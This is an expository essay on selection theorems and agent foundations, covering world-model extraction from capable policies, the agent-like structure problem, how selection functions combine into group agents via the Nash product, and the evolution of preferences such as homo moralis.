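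A traveller cannot rank an €80 flight with two stops against a €150 direct one. We can describe her as two sub-agents, one that wants a low fare and one that wants few stops. She swaps tickets only if the swap helps at least one sub-agent and harms neither. She therefore refuses to swap either ticket for the other, so her final ticket depends on her first. But no series of swaps can take her from a €75 flight with two stops to an €80 flight with two stops, because each swap leaves both sub-agents at least as well off as before.

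On this argument, selection against certain losses favours agents with several utility functions, one for each sub-agent. Such agents reach outcomes that can't be improved for one sub-agent without harming another. Wentworth proved this for choices that don't involve chance and only conjectured the version with probabilities. The result does not show that the traveller's brain contains two separate parts.

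### Objections to the programme

DragonGod likes selection theorems because they might apply to every training method, much as some results about algorithms hold on every computer. For example, no method of sorting by comparing pairs can always put three items in order with two comparisons, because two yes-or-no answers distinguish at most four cases and three items have six possible orders.

But DragonGod doubts that "agent" is the right category. Language models that have only learned to predict text are powerful, yet they don't fit the usual picture of something that pursues goals. We can describe a calculator as an agent, but doing so doesn't help us predict what it will do. DragonGod would therefore study all products of optimisation, from brains to sorting algorithms, and ask what properties the process gave them. This would avoid assuming that the products are agents, though a theorem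 about which products survive would still need some description of the possible ones.

About two years after Wentworth's post, Thomas Kwa raised a more practical worry. Kwa valued the idea that arguments about coherence should rest on selection, but had seen little research on selection theorems since the post and suggested that such theorems might be too hard for the field at that stage. Linda Linsefors, however, mentioned a 2021 paper she wrote with Caspar Oesterheld and others, which Wentworth accepted as a selection theorem. It studies learning algorithms in environments where the reward depends on the probabilities of the agent's actions as well as on the action it takes.

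### Extracting a model from a policy

Suppose a robot can press the button on an unreliable vending machine any number of times, and each press works with probability 0.8. An observer can give the robot goals and watch how it responds, but cannot try the machine. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer can still estimate this probability if the robot is good enough at goals with many steps.

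The environment is assumed to have finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state and does not randomise. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a series of fixed steps or find an engineer.

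The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the vending machine, an optimal agent with n = 101 gives an error of at most 0.057. If the agent only has to be half as successful as the best possible agent, the bound rises to 0.08, but increasing n to 401 lowers it to 0.04. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it pursues long enough goals.

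The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two predictions. The observer asks the robot to press the button ten times and get either at most r successes or more than r. The robot's actions show which half of the goal it is pursuing.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | more than 7 |
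| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 8 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | at most 9 |

An optimal robot switches at r = 8, the median number of successes. This median always differs from 10P by at most 1, so the observer learns that P lies between 0.7 and 0.9. A robot that only has to be half as successful as the best one could instead switch at r = 9. More presses give a more precise estimate, and the observer can repeat the procedure for all the other transitions.

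Long goals matter because an agent that only cares about the next state need not know any probabilities. If one machine works with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5, the robot only needs to know which is better, and would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such immediate goals gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities.

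They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random sequences of moves, using longer sequences to produce more capable agents, and repeated each experiment ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, the average error of the extracted model was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. This is encouraging evidence that the result does not depend on competence at every goal, although the environment was very small.

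*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise or see only part of the state, and shows that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough.

The extracted model describes the real environment, unlike the probabilities in a coherence theorem. Richens and colleagues note that Savage's method can assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random and has learned nothing about the world. Their theorem excludes such a policy because it requires success. But they claim to prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

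### World models and memory from average performance

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement to do well at every goal with a requirement to do well on average, and allows the agent to randomise. The proof turns prediction into betting. Suppose an event has probability 0.8, so that betting on it succeeds with probability 0.8 and betting against it with probability 0.2. An agent's regret is the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible one. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its regret here is 0.75w, so a regret of 0.03 means that w is 0.04. In general,

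δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

where m is the distance between the event's probability and ½. For an event with probability 0.51, an agent with a regret of 0.03 could make the wrong bet about three quarters of the time. Low regret therefore reveals much about how the agent handles clear cases and little about near coin flips.

Nayebi applies this to the same kind of goal as in the vending machine example, now averaging over all transitions and all values of r. If the average regret is δ̄, the average error of the extracted model is at most

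t/√n + δ̄/c

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. Here t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), and γ can be any number between 0 and ½. With γ = 0.3, t is 2 and c is 0.75. For 10,000 trials and an average regret of 0.03, the two main terms are 0.02 and 0.04. More trials reduce the first but not the second, so in this version longer goals cannot fully make up for poor performance.

The model gives the probability of each next state after each action, but not how the results of different actions are related. Nayebi proves that even a perfect model of the transition probabilities does not determine that relationship. The extracted model therefore corresponds to A→ΔB and not to Δ(A→B), so the commuter could not use it to work out whether the train and the bus tend to be late together.

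Nayebi's main advance concerns agents that cannot see the whole state and must rely on memory. Suppose the commuter sees the same quiet street every morning, but the previous night's news may have reported a strike. If it did, the train will run with probability 0.2, and otherwise with probability 0.8. If her memory is the same in both cases, she must bet the same way in both. Whatever she bets, her success rate averages 0.5 over the two cases, while the best possible rate is 0.8, so her average regret, as a fraction of the best rate, is 0.375. If such cases make up a fifth of the evaluation, they add 0.075 to her overall regret. Any agent with lower overall regret than this must remember something that distinguishes the two cases.

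An observer cannot tell from simple bets what probability an agent assigns to an event. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, in which the probabilities differ but an optimal agent makes the same bet on each event in both environments. To recover the probabilities, an observer can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the event has probability 0.72 and the lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent prefers the event to seven of the ten lotteries, which gives an estimate of 0.7. With K lotteries, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average regret on these choices.

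Other results follow from more specific sets of tasks. If the agent faces several groups of tasks, its memory must keep the distinctions that matter in each group, which Nayebi calls informational modularity. If hidden conditions reverse which bet is best, the agent must keep track of those conditions, and Nayebi compares such memories to moods that influence many kinds of behaviour. The theorems don't fully justify these names, because an agent could keep all these distinctions in one memory with no separate modules.

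Nayebi also shows that two successful agents must have the same memory states, up to relabelling, if each remembers only the distinctions that the tasks require. The theorem assumes this condition, which low regret alone would not guarantee. Nayebi stresses that all of these conclusions depend on the tasks, since no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that no task tests.

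### Goals that vary and contexts that vary

The agents in both theorems have the type H×G→A, or H×G→ΔA if they randomise, where H is the set of histories and G is the set of goals. They act in one environment and receive different goals, whereas a selection function represents fixed preferences and receives different contexts. The robot's input doesn't include how often the vending machine works, so the robot must already contain that information if it does well. The argument would not apply to a commuter who receives the whole context as input, because she needs to store nothing about trains.

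We can still describe an optimal agent of this type with a selection function. For a given history and goal, let p(a) be the highest probability of achieving the goal after taking action a. Then p is a context whose outcomes are probabilities, and the agent always chooses an action in argmax(p), though it need not calculate p. The theorems show that an observer could estimate the transition probabilities from the agent's behaviour and use them to calculate p.

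### Whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure

In 2019 Garrabrant asked whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, for example with a model of the world, a goal, and a search for actions that lead to the goal. A giant look-up table that lists a good action for every situation seems to be a counterexample. Garrabrant replied that finding that table among all the useless ones might have required an agent, so the agent-like structure could be in the table's history. When a reader in the discussion asked about a digger wasp that repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, Garrabrant was willing to count the evolutionary process that produced the wasp as the agent.

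In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth asked for a proof or disproof that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Alex Flint suggested some difficult cases in the comments, including a virus that makes a whole population cough. Adam Jermyn replied that a virus that cannot evolve stops succeeding once people become immune or develop a vaccine. Wentworth agreed that the steering has to be robust and said he had meant to include this condition.

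Flint's more serious counterexample is a program that never stores its beliefs. Suppose the program decides how many minutes before work a commuter should leave home. It repeatedly guesses a journey time at random, checks how well the guess fits past journeys, and moves its plan slightly towards the guess, moving further when the fit is better. If the only guesses are 30 and 50 minutes, and 30 fits three times as well, the plan settles near 35 minutes. The program stores the plan but no overall estimate of how likely each journey time is. Flint admits that mixing modelling and planning this way generally takes more computation, and thinks it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient programs keep them separate.

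Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to turn the question into mathematics. The proposal has four steps:

1. Run every policy in a large class in every environment in another class, and score its performance up to time t.
2. Discard the policies that fall short of ideal performance by more than δ.
3. Discard the policies whose descriptions are longer than n. This removes look-up tables, since a table for 20 yes-or-no observations already needs more than a million rows.
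4. Give each remaining policy a score from 0 to 1 for how agent-like its structure is, and prove that this score must approach 1 as the policies run for longer and perform better.

The environments must be varied, because a policy of following the left wall could succeed every time in a class of only simple mazes. The length limit must also be high enough to allow at least one real agent. The hardest part is the score in the last step, which nobody has defined. Altair says the proposal is therefore not yet even a conjecture, and would be equally excited by a proof that some policies perform well without any agent-like structure.

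A definition would have to distinguish between programs that give the same output. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* begins with the sequence 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221, and notes that one can find patterns in it without knowing the rule. The rule is that each number describes the one before it, so 21 means "two 1s", but a program could also print these five numbers from a stored list. Preferring the shorter program would favour the rule only when the list is long enough.

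The theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Nayebi answer part of Garrabrant's question. Altair's working description of an agent consists of a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. The theorems show that successful agents must contain the information in a world model, and Nayebi's also shows which distinctions an agent's memory must preserve. But neither theorem limits the length of the agent's program, so a large enough look-up table satisfies both, and an observer could extract a world model from the table. The theorems do not show that the agent plans, and they cannot show what it values because someone else supplies the goal in both.

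## Whether several agents together form an agent of the same type

Wentworth described a single traveller as two sub-agents. We can also start with two agents and ask whether the pair is an agent of the same type as its members. People often talk about groups as if they were agents. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example "country A wants X", and point out that such statements are approximate but can still help us predict what countries will do. Hedges goes further in the thesis on open games, requiring that a theory not treat a group of players as fundamentally different from a player, because otherwise we can no longer understand large systems by combining what we know about their parts.

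### The Nash product

Suppose two agents choose at the same time, one from X with the multi-valued selection function ε and the other from Y with δ. A joint game g: X×Y→R gives the outcome of each pair of choices. The Nash product ε⊕δ takes this game and returns its selection equilibria:

(x, y) ∈ (ε⊕δ)(g) if and only if x ∈ ε(λx′. g(x′, y)) and y ∈ δ(λy′. g(x, y′))

Each agent's choice must be acceptable in that agent's unilateral context. The type of ε⊕δ is (X×Y→R)→P(X×Y), so the pair also has a multi-valued selection function, whose actions are pairs of choices. Nardo calls this operation the "Nash sum" in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* (2023) and notes that the order and grouping of the agents make no difference. We can therefore add a third agent to a pair in the same way as to a single agent.

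Nardo opens the post by asking whether a satisficer would cooperate with a quantiliser in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the satisficer's anchor is to cooperate. Defecting always gives a higher payoff, so the satisficer accepts both actions. A quantiliser with q = 0.2 accepts only defecting, because half of its actions are better than cooperating. The pair then accepts two profiles, and the quantiliser defects in both. With q = 0.6, the quantiliser also accepts both actions, so the pair accepts all four profiles, including mutual cooperation.

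### What a pair can lose

Two total selection functions can have a Nash product that is not total. In matching pennies, each player has an acceptable action in every unilateral context, but the pair accepts no profile. As Nardo puts it, a model of an agent can work perfectly when the agent is alone and fail when several such agents interact. Most small games still have an equilibrium. If neither player is ever indifferent between heads and tails, each has one best reply to heads and one to tails. That allows four patterns of reply per player and 16 combinations. Only the two combinations in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ have no equilibrium.

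Two utility maximisers can also form a pair that does not maximise utility. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair accepts only mutual defection, even though both players would get higher payoffs from mutual cooperation. The pair is therefore not maximising any utility function that rises whenever both players' payoffs rise.

No other utility function on outcomes works either. Suppose that when only one player defects, a court now awards the 3 to the player who cooperated:

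| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Row defects | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so the pair accepts only mutual cooperation. Both games have the same four attainable outcomes, but a utility function would have to rank (1, 1) above (2, 2) in the original game and below it in the new one. Defining the utility function on pairs of action and outcome does not help, because mutual cooperation gives (2, 2) and mutual defection gives (1, 1) in both games. The pair is therefore harder to represent than the commuter who likes cycling, who does have a utility function of that kind.

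The third property a pair can lose is closedness. In Nardo's example, Angelica is babysitting her cousin Tommy, and each child has a cookie. If only Angelica is awake, she steals Tommy's cookie. If only Tommy is awake, he causes mayhem and both get into trouble. Otherwise each child keeps one cookie. A cookie is worth 1, and mayhem leaves each child with −1. Angelica's payoff is listed first.

| | Tommy awake | Tommy asleep |
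|---|---|---|
| Angelica awake | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Angelica asleep | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

When both children are awake, neither wants to fall asleep. When both are asleep, Angelica would rather wake up and take the second cookie. The pair therefore accepts both being awake and rejects both being asleep, although both profiles lead to the outcome (1, 1). So the pair is not closed, even though each child alone is closed because each maximises a payoff.

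Nardo wonders in a footnote whether "group-level deontology" might arise from "individual-level consequentialism". That description seems too grand, because neither child follows a rule about sleeping. The pair treats the two profiles differently only because Angelica would gain by changing her choice in one of them.

### Nardo's argument from composition

Nardo concludes that we should describe agents by functions of type (X→R)→P(X) rather than any narrower type. Matching pennies shows that the type must allow an agent to accept nothing, and the example of the two children shows that the functions must return actions rather than outcomes. With a quantifier, we could record only that the outcome (1, 1) is good, so we would have to treat both profiles alike.

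A reader asked whether it was trivial that the Nash product has this type. Nardo agreed that the mathematics is trivial, but said the result gives a reason to choose the type. If we defined agents by utility functions, quantifiers or rankings of outcomes, the equilibria between agents would not define another agent. With selection functions, definitions for groups reduce to definitions for one agent. For example, an equilibrium between ten players is an acceptable action of the agent they form.

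One objection is that the type is too broad to reveal much about its members. It contains every function with the right input and output, so any rule for combining agents would produce another member of the type, even a rule under which groups never accept anything. Suppose two agents have two actions each and there are two possible outcomes. There are then 16 joint games and 16 sets of action profiles, which gives 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, selection functions for the pair. Two utility maximisers can form only nine of these, because each can rank the two outcomes in three ways.

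The Nash products of any number of utility maximisers form a much smaller class than all selection functions, and this class also meets Nardo's requirement, because combining two of these products always gives another. Nardo's argument therefore shows that utility functions are too narrow to describe groups, but not that we need every selection function. However, the definition of the smaller class refers to a group's members, so we would still need a way to recognise such a group from its behaviour alone.

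The Nash product also falls short of what Hedges wants from composition. Hedges compares a well-designed part to a department in a company, which others can deal with without knowing how it works inside. The description of such a part should stay about equally complex as the system grows. But a group of ten agents with two actions each has 1,024 joint actions, and its context must give an outcome for every one. (An open game can hide moves that pass only between its own parts.)

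The result also depends on what we assume the other members do when one member changes their action. The Nash product holds the others' actions fixed. In a section marked as speculative, Nardo considers two players who are exact copies and who each expect the other to choose the same action as they do. Each then compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with a payoff of 1 for mutual defection, so both cooperate.

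Nardo also pairs an ordinary maximiser with a satisficer who reasons this way and uses cooperation as the anchor. The satisficer cooperates and the maximiser defects. A reader pointed out that this contradicts Nardo's assumption that the two would almost certainly choose alike. If we enforce that assumption, no profile remains, and the pair is again not total.

### When an equilibrium must exist

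If the players in matching pennies may randomise, they are in equilibrium when both show heads half the time. In 2013 Hedges extended Nash's theorem about such equilibria from maximisers to players with other quantifiers, provided that they meet four conditions:

- We can average outcomes, as we can with sums of money.
- In every context, some action leads to a good outcome.
- If two outcomes are good, every average of them is good too.
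- If a series of contexts approaches p, and outcomes that are good in those contexts approach r, then r is good in p.

An employee who counts as good any salary at least as high as her current one meets all four conditions, even if no employer offers some of those salaries. The judge who wants to back the winner fails the first condition, because no outcome lies halfway between A winning and B winning. The wine drinker fails the last condition. Suppose four wines cost €20, €30, €45 and slightly more than €45. The second-highest price is €45 however small the difference between the top two, but it drops to €30 when the top two are equal.

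The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A player who wants exactly the average of the available payoffs may fail the second condition because no single action gives that average. But that player can always get the average by choosing every action with equal probability.

Hedges gives each player a separate set of outcomes because of the last condition. Suppose instead that outcomes were pairs of payoffs, and player 1 had to choose between (1, 0) and (1 + h, 5), taking the first if they tie. For any positive h, player 1 takes the second and player 2 gets 5. At h = 0, player 1 takes the first and player 2's payoff drops to 0. If player 1's outcomes include only player 1's own payoff, the outcome changes continuously from 1 + h to 1 as h falls to 0.

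The theorem guarantees that every player's expected outcome is good, which is a weaker condition than selection equilibrium. The two are equivalent for maximisers, but for other players a good outcome can come from an unacceptable action, as in the beauty contest. Randomising also restores totality only in part, because the actions are now probability distributions and the theorem applies only to games in which the outcome of randomising is the average of the outcomes of the actions involved.

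The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the equilibrium. Its proof applies a fixed-point theorem to the function that takes each profile to the players' best responses, showing that some profile is a best response to itself. The sequential product, by contrast, computes the play. Hedges's thesis cites a result that computing even approximate Nash equilibria is infeasible in general, so real groups may often settle for something rougher.

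### Combining agents who are nearly optimal

The definition of approximation that Ghani uses for open games also works for selection functions. For a margin m, the approximate version T_m(ε) of a selection function ε accepts every action that ε would accept after some change of at most m to each payoff.

For a maximiser with finitely many actions, this means accepting every action within 2m of the best, because we can raise the payoff of one action by m and lower the others by m. The definition also covers agents who do not maximise. If wines cost €20, €30 and €45 and each price could be wrong by €6, the man who orders the second-most-expensive wine would also accept the €20 one, since the first two might cost €26 and €24. He would still reject the €45 wine, because it costs at least €39 and the others cost at most €36.

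Ghani first tried defining an approximate choice as one close to an optimal action, but found that this behaved worse mathematically. With the definition based on payoffs, anything acceptable after allowing a margin of m and then another of n is also acceptable with a single margin of m + n.

The main result concerns the Nash product, with each player caring about a separate payoff. If we can always tell whether two actions are the same, as we can in any finite game, then

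T_m(ε⊕δ) = T_m(ε) ⊕ T_m(δ)

A profile is an approximate equilibrium of the group exactly when each member's action is approximately acceptable to that member. One direction is easy, because changing every payoff in a game by at most m changes each player's unilateral context by at most m.

The other direction also holds, which surprised Ghani. Suppose each player's action would be acceptable after some small change to that player's own context. We need a single game that contains both changes. Player 1's context consists of the first payoffs in one column, and player 2's consists of the second payoffs in one row. The column and row share only one cell, where one change affects the first payoff and the other affects the second, so we can always make both changes.

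In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's payoff is always 1 lower from cooperating than from defecting, so with m = ½ each player accepts both actions, and all four profiles are approximate equilibria. For mutual cooperation, the required game gives each player 2.5 for either action when the other cooperates.

It matters here that the players have separate payoffs. If one player wanted the same number high and the other wanted it low, the first might need a higher number in the shared cell and the second a lower one.

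Joining open games in sequence preserves only the easy direction, and Ghani thinks the other direction is unlikely to hold. Suppose player 2 passes the same payoff back to player 1 whichever move player 1 makes. Then no change to the final payoffs can make one of player 1's moves better than another, but a direct change to player 1's context can.

Ghani also uses the margin to define a distance between two selection functions. The distance is the smallest m for which each function's approximate version, with margin m, accepts every action the other function accepts. A maximiser and an agent who accepts anything within 1 of the best are ½ apart. If we replace every member of a group with one at most m away, the group's Nash product moves by at most m, however large the group is.

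This guarantee covers which profiles are acceptable, but not how well the group does. A small change in how the members choose can greatly change what the group achieves. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 but raises the other player's by 100. Two maximisers both defect and get nothing. Two agents who accept any payoff within 1 of the best may still both defect, but they may also both cooperate and get 99 each.

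### Narrower types for groups

Combining agents of some much narrower types also produces an agent of the same type. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes an agent as a probability distribution P over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes the agent favours. The agent's utility for an outcome o is log P(o). A group's probability for each outcome is proportional to the product of its members' probabilities for that outcome, each raised to the power of that member's weight, so the result is always another distribution over outcomes.

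They then ask whether each member gains by joining, meaning that the member's expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. Suppose two friends are choosing dinner:

| | Italian | Thai | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Friend 2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Both, with equal weights | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Each friend's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360. Lee and colleagues prove that a group's members cannot all gain if there are only two outcomes, or if the group simply averages their probabilities. Averaging amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, and here it would lower both friends' expected utility to −0.417.

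The friends gain because the group chooses Italian more often than either would alone. But each would do even better by always choosing Italian, so neither maximises utility. A distribution over outcomes also takes no context as input, so it does not determine what an agent would do if its actions had different consequences.

Researchers disagree about a similar question in active inference, a theory in which agents predict what they will observe and act to make their predictions come true. *As One and Many* (2024) argues that a group of such agents can form a larger agent of the same kind if the group maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. In a post for the CyberCat Institute (2024), Hedges reports a conjecture, made with Smithe, that if several connected parts learn to predict and to infer causes at the same time, their interaction may stop them from reaching true beliefs,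 even when the environment never changes.

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, which treats the group as a single rational agent, correctly predicts how the group responds to changes. In one of their examples, a learning program combines a critic, which tries to predict reward accurately, with an actor, which maximises the predicted reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two together maximise the real reward, although neither part does. They also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of its members responds to changes elsewhere, provided that the simpler model distinguishes all the situations the group can observe.

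The idea was tested in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country pollutes. The test was whether treating each country as one utility maximiser could predict the results of changing the citizens' preferences. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay the same.

| Voting rule | Error of the model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
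| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as a utility maximiser works well when its citizens decide by median vote or by the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others. This does worse than the baseline when a randomly chosen citizen decides, although every citizen maximises utility under all three rules. The simulation is simple, and the researchers gave countries a utility function of the same form as the citizens'. Even so, the result shows that one cannot tell whether a group acts like a utility maximiser without knowing how its members' choices combine.

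## What selection on outcomes forces a selection function to be

An employer who dismisses everyone who arrives late is selecting among ways of choosing a route, but the employer sees only who is on time. To work out which ways of choosing survive, we give each outcome a score v: R→ℝ, here 1 for on time and 0 for late. Let μ(p) be the share of mornings on which the context is p. An employee with the single-valued selection function ε then has the average score

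S(ε) = Σ μ(p) · v(p(ε(p)))

where the sum runs over all contexts. With finitely many actions and outcomes, ε has the highest possible score if and only if it chooses from argmax(v∘p) in every context that occurs, meaning every p with μ(p) > 0.

We can prove this by maximising each term of the sum separately, because an employee's choice in one context doesn't limit her choice in another. The term for p is largest when ε(p) is in argmax(v∘p). If p occurs and ε(p) is outside that set, moving ε(p) into the set raises the sum. If p never occurs, its term is zero whatever ε(p) is.

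### What the score leaves open

An employee who accepts several routes may take any of them. To be sure of the highest score, she must accept at least one route in every context that occurs, and every route she accepts must be in argmax(v∘p).

Suppose all eight contexts occur. When exactly one route is on time, she must accept only that route. In each of the three contexts where two routes are on time, she can accept either or both, which gives three possibilities. In each of the two contexts where all three routes have the same outcome, she can accept any of the seven non-empty sets of routes. So 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 1,323 of her 5,764,801 possible ways of choosing remain.

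Only one of the 1,323 survivors has a utility representation on {on time, late}. The others, which include the commuter who cycles whenever the bicycle will get her there on time, are all total and context-independent. They are not closed, because each treats differently some routes that lead to the same outcome, and an employer who scores only outcomes cannot select against that.

If two outcomes have the same score, selection does not force context-independence either. Suppose the employer does not care whether staff arrive early or exactly on time. An employee can then arrive early when two routes would get her there early, but exactly on time when only one route would.

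Selection on outcomes constrains a selection function even less in contexts that never occur. If the cycle path has never closed, an employee who always cycles has a perfect record, and so does one who checks all three routes every morning. The employer can't tell from their records which is which. When the path closes for the first time, the employee who always cycles is late even if the trains are running.

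### Selection that tolerates some errors

Real selectors usually keep agents that do well enough. Call the highest attainable score in a context, minus the score the agent gets, its regret in that context. A choice outside argmax(v∘p) is an error. If every error costs at least c and errors occur in a share e of cases, the average regret is at least c·e, so

e ≤ average regret / c

If an agent's average regret is 0.02 and each error has a regret of at least 0.1, the agent errs in at most 20% of cases. This bound cannot be improved, since an agent that makes an error with a regret of exactly 0.1 in every fifth case has an average regret of 0.02.

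The minimum cost does a lot of work here. Without it, an agent could choose something 0.02 worse than the best option every single time. The errors can also all fall in the same place. If the train drivers strike on 5% of mornings and a wrong choice then costs 0.4, an employee can be wrong on every strike morning and right on all the others, and her average regret is still 0.02. (For the same reason, the bound that Nayebi proves for wrong bets on clear cases is weak when clear cases are rare.)

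### What the agent can see

So far ε has received the whole context, so the employee knew what every route would lead to. Usually she sees only a signal, such as a rumour of a strike. Selection then acts on her policy, a function from signals to actions, and for each signal the best policy picks an action with the highest average score given that signal.

This version of the earlier strike-rumour example has only the train and the bus. In 100 mornings there are 25 rumours, 15 of them true, and 5 strikes without a rumour. Only a strike delays the train, and the bus is on time half the time.

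| What she learns each morning | Best policy | Mornings on time |
|---|---|---|
| which routes will be on time | take one that will be | 90 |
| whether there is a rumour | bus after a rumour, otherwise train | 82.5 |
| nothing | always take the train | 80 |

If she learns nothing, a constant action is optimal. The employer then keeps the staff who take the train every day. Their behaviour takes no input, so it has type X. A theorem which concludes that selection produces functions of type (X→R)→X therefore depends on the assumption that the agents receive contexts, or can predict them from what they see.

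Even when the signal is good, selection determines only the agent's policy, not how the agent arrives at it. Suppose a commuter wants to be late, but expects the late routes to be on time and the others to be late. She picks a route she expects to be late, and so arrives on time whenever that is possible. A colleague who wants to be punctual and has accurate beliefs has the same record. We can therefore split the same policy into a prediction and a selection function in either of these two ways, and the employer's score is the same for both.

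### The same choices from a table and from a planner

S(ε) depends only on which action ε returns in each context, so a look-up table and a program that compares outcomes get the same score for any v and μ if they make the same choices. We need another premise to conclude anything about internal structure.

Limited memory is one pressure that could favour comparing outcomes over storing an action for every context. An agent with ten actions and ten possible outcomes has ten billion contexts, and a table with one action for each takes about 4 gigabytes. A program that checks the ten outcomes in turn and remembers the best so far needs perhaps a few hundred bytes. If the selector subtracts a small amount from the score for every byte, the program scores higher than the table. But "always take the train" is shorter still, and it scores highest if the penalty per byte is large enough. A penalty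 on computing time could favour the table, because looking up one entry is quicker than comparing ten outcomes.

Another candidate is a variety of goals, where the selector changes v from task to task and tells the agent which v applies. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten outcomes without ties, so a table covering them all would take about 15 million gigabytes, while the program only needs to read v. Richens et al. and Nayebi also rely on many goals, but their conclusions are about the information in a policy, not the program that computes it.

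### When the other agents are also under selection

The theorem treats μ as given, but in a game the other players help create each player's context, and their ways of choosing are also under selection. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach. People's preferences determine their actions, their actions determine their material payoffs, and those payoffs determine which preferences spread.

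Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, study how stable outcomes depend on whether randomly matched players always, never or sometimes observe their opponent's preferences. If they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium (one where each player would lose by switching) is stable. If they always do, a stable outcome must be efficient.

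These conditions give different results in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, but mutual cooperation is efficient.

The result for hidden preferences resembles the theorem about the employer. Nobody can react to preferences they cannot see, so all types face the same distribution of contexts, and those that choose from argmax in each context earn the highest average payoff. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* likewise conclude that only material preferences can survive.

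When preferences are visible, an agent's selection function changes the contexts it meets, so μ depends on ε. Suppose everybody defects and earns 1. A few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, so they accept either action in every context. They can defect against the residents, earning 1, and cooperate with each other, earning 3. The residents never earn more than 1, so mutual defection is not stable.

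Visible preferences can also work as a commitment. In the game we solved by backward induction, player 1 chose L because player 2 would reply with l, and player 2 got 1. If player 1 can see that player 2 would reply r to any move, player 1 chooses R and player 2 gets 3, but if player 1 cannot see this, player 1 chooses L and player 2 gets 0.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel show in *What to maximize if you must* (2007) that players in nearly all games do better if their preferences depart to some degree from their real payoffs, and that this holds for nearly every kind of departure. They present this as an objection to the common argument that evolution justifies treating people as payoff maximisers.

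### Homo moralis

When preferences are hidden, selection favours selfish maximisers only if people meet at random. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) lets people meet others of their own type more often than chance would imply, as happens among relatives or people who share a culture. The index of assortativity, σ, is the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another member of that type. If siblings each copy the preferences of one parent at random, σ is ½ for interactions between them, because when one sibling has a rare type, almost certainly only one parent has it, and the other sibling copies that parent with probability ½.

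Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from playing x against somebody who plays y. If everybody plays x, the residents earn π(x, x). A rare newcomer who plays x′ earns on average

(1 − σ)π(x′, x) + σπ(x′, x′)

Newcomers can't do better than residents if x′ = x maximises this expression. A population whose members maximise it themselves is already playing such an x, so newcomers have nothing left to exploit. Alger and Weibull call people with these preferences *homo moralis*. Their utility function is

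u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

where κ is the degree of morality. The first payoff is what the player actually gets, and the second is what she would get if the other player did the same as she does. With κ = 0 she is selfish, and with κ = 1 she follows a version of Kant's rule to act only as one could want everyone to act. The main theorem is that selection favours κ = σ, under conditions that include a unique best reply.

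In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a cooperator gives *homo moralis* a utility of 3, and defecting gives 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ. Cooperating is therefore best when κ ≥ ½. Against a defector, cooperating gives 3κ and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is best when κ ≥ ⅓.

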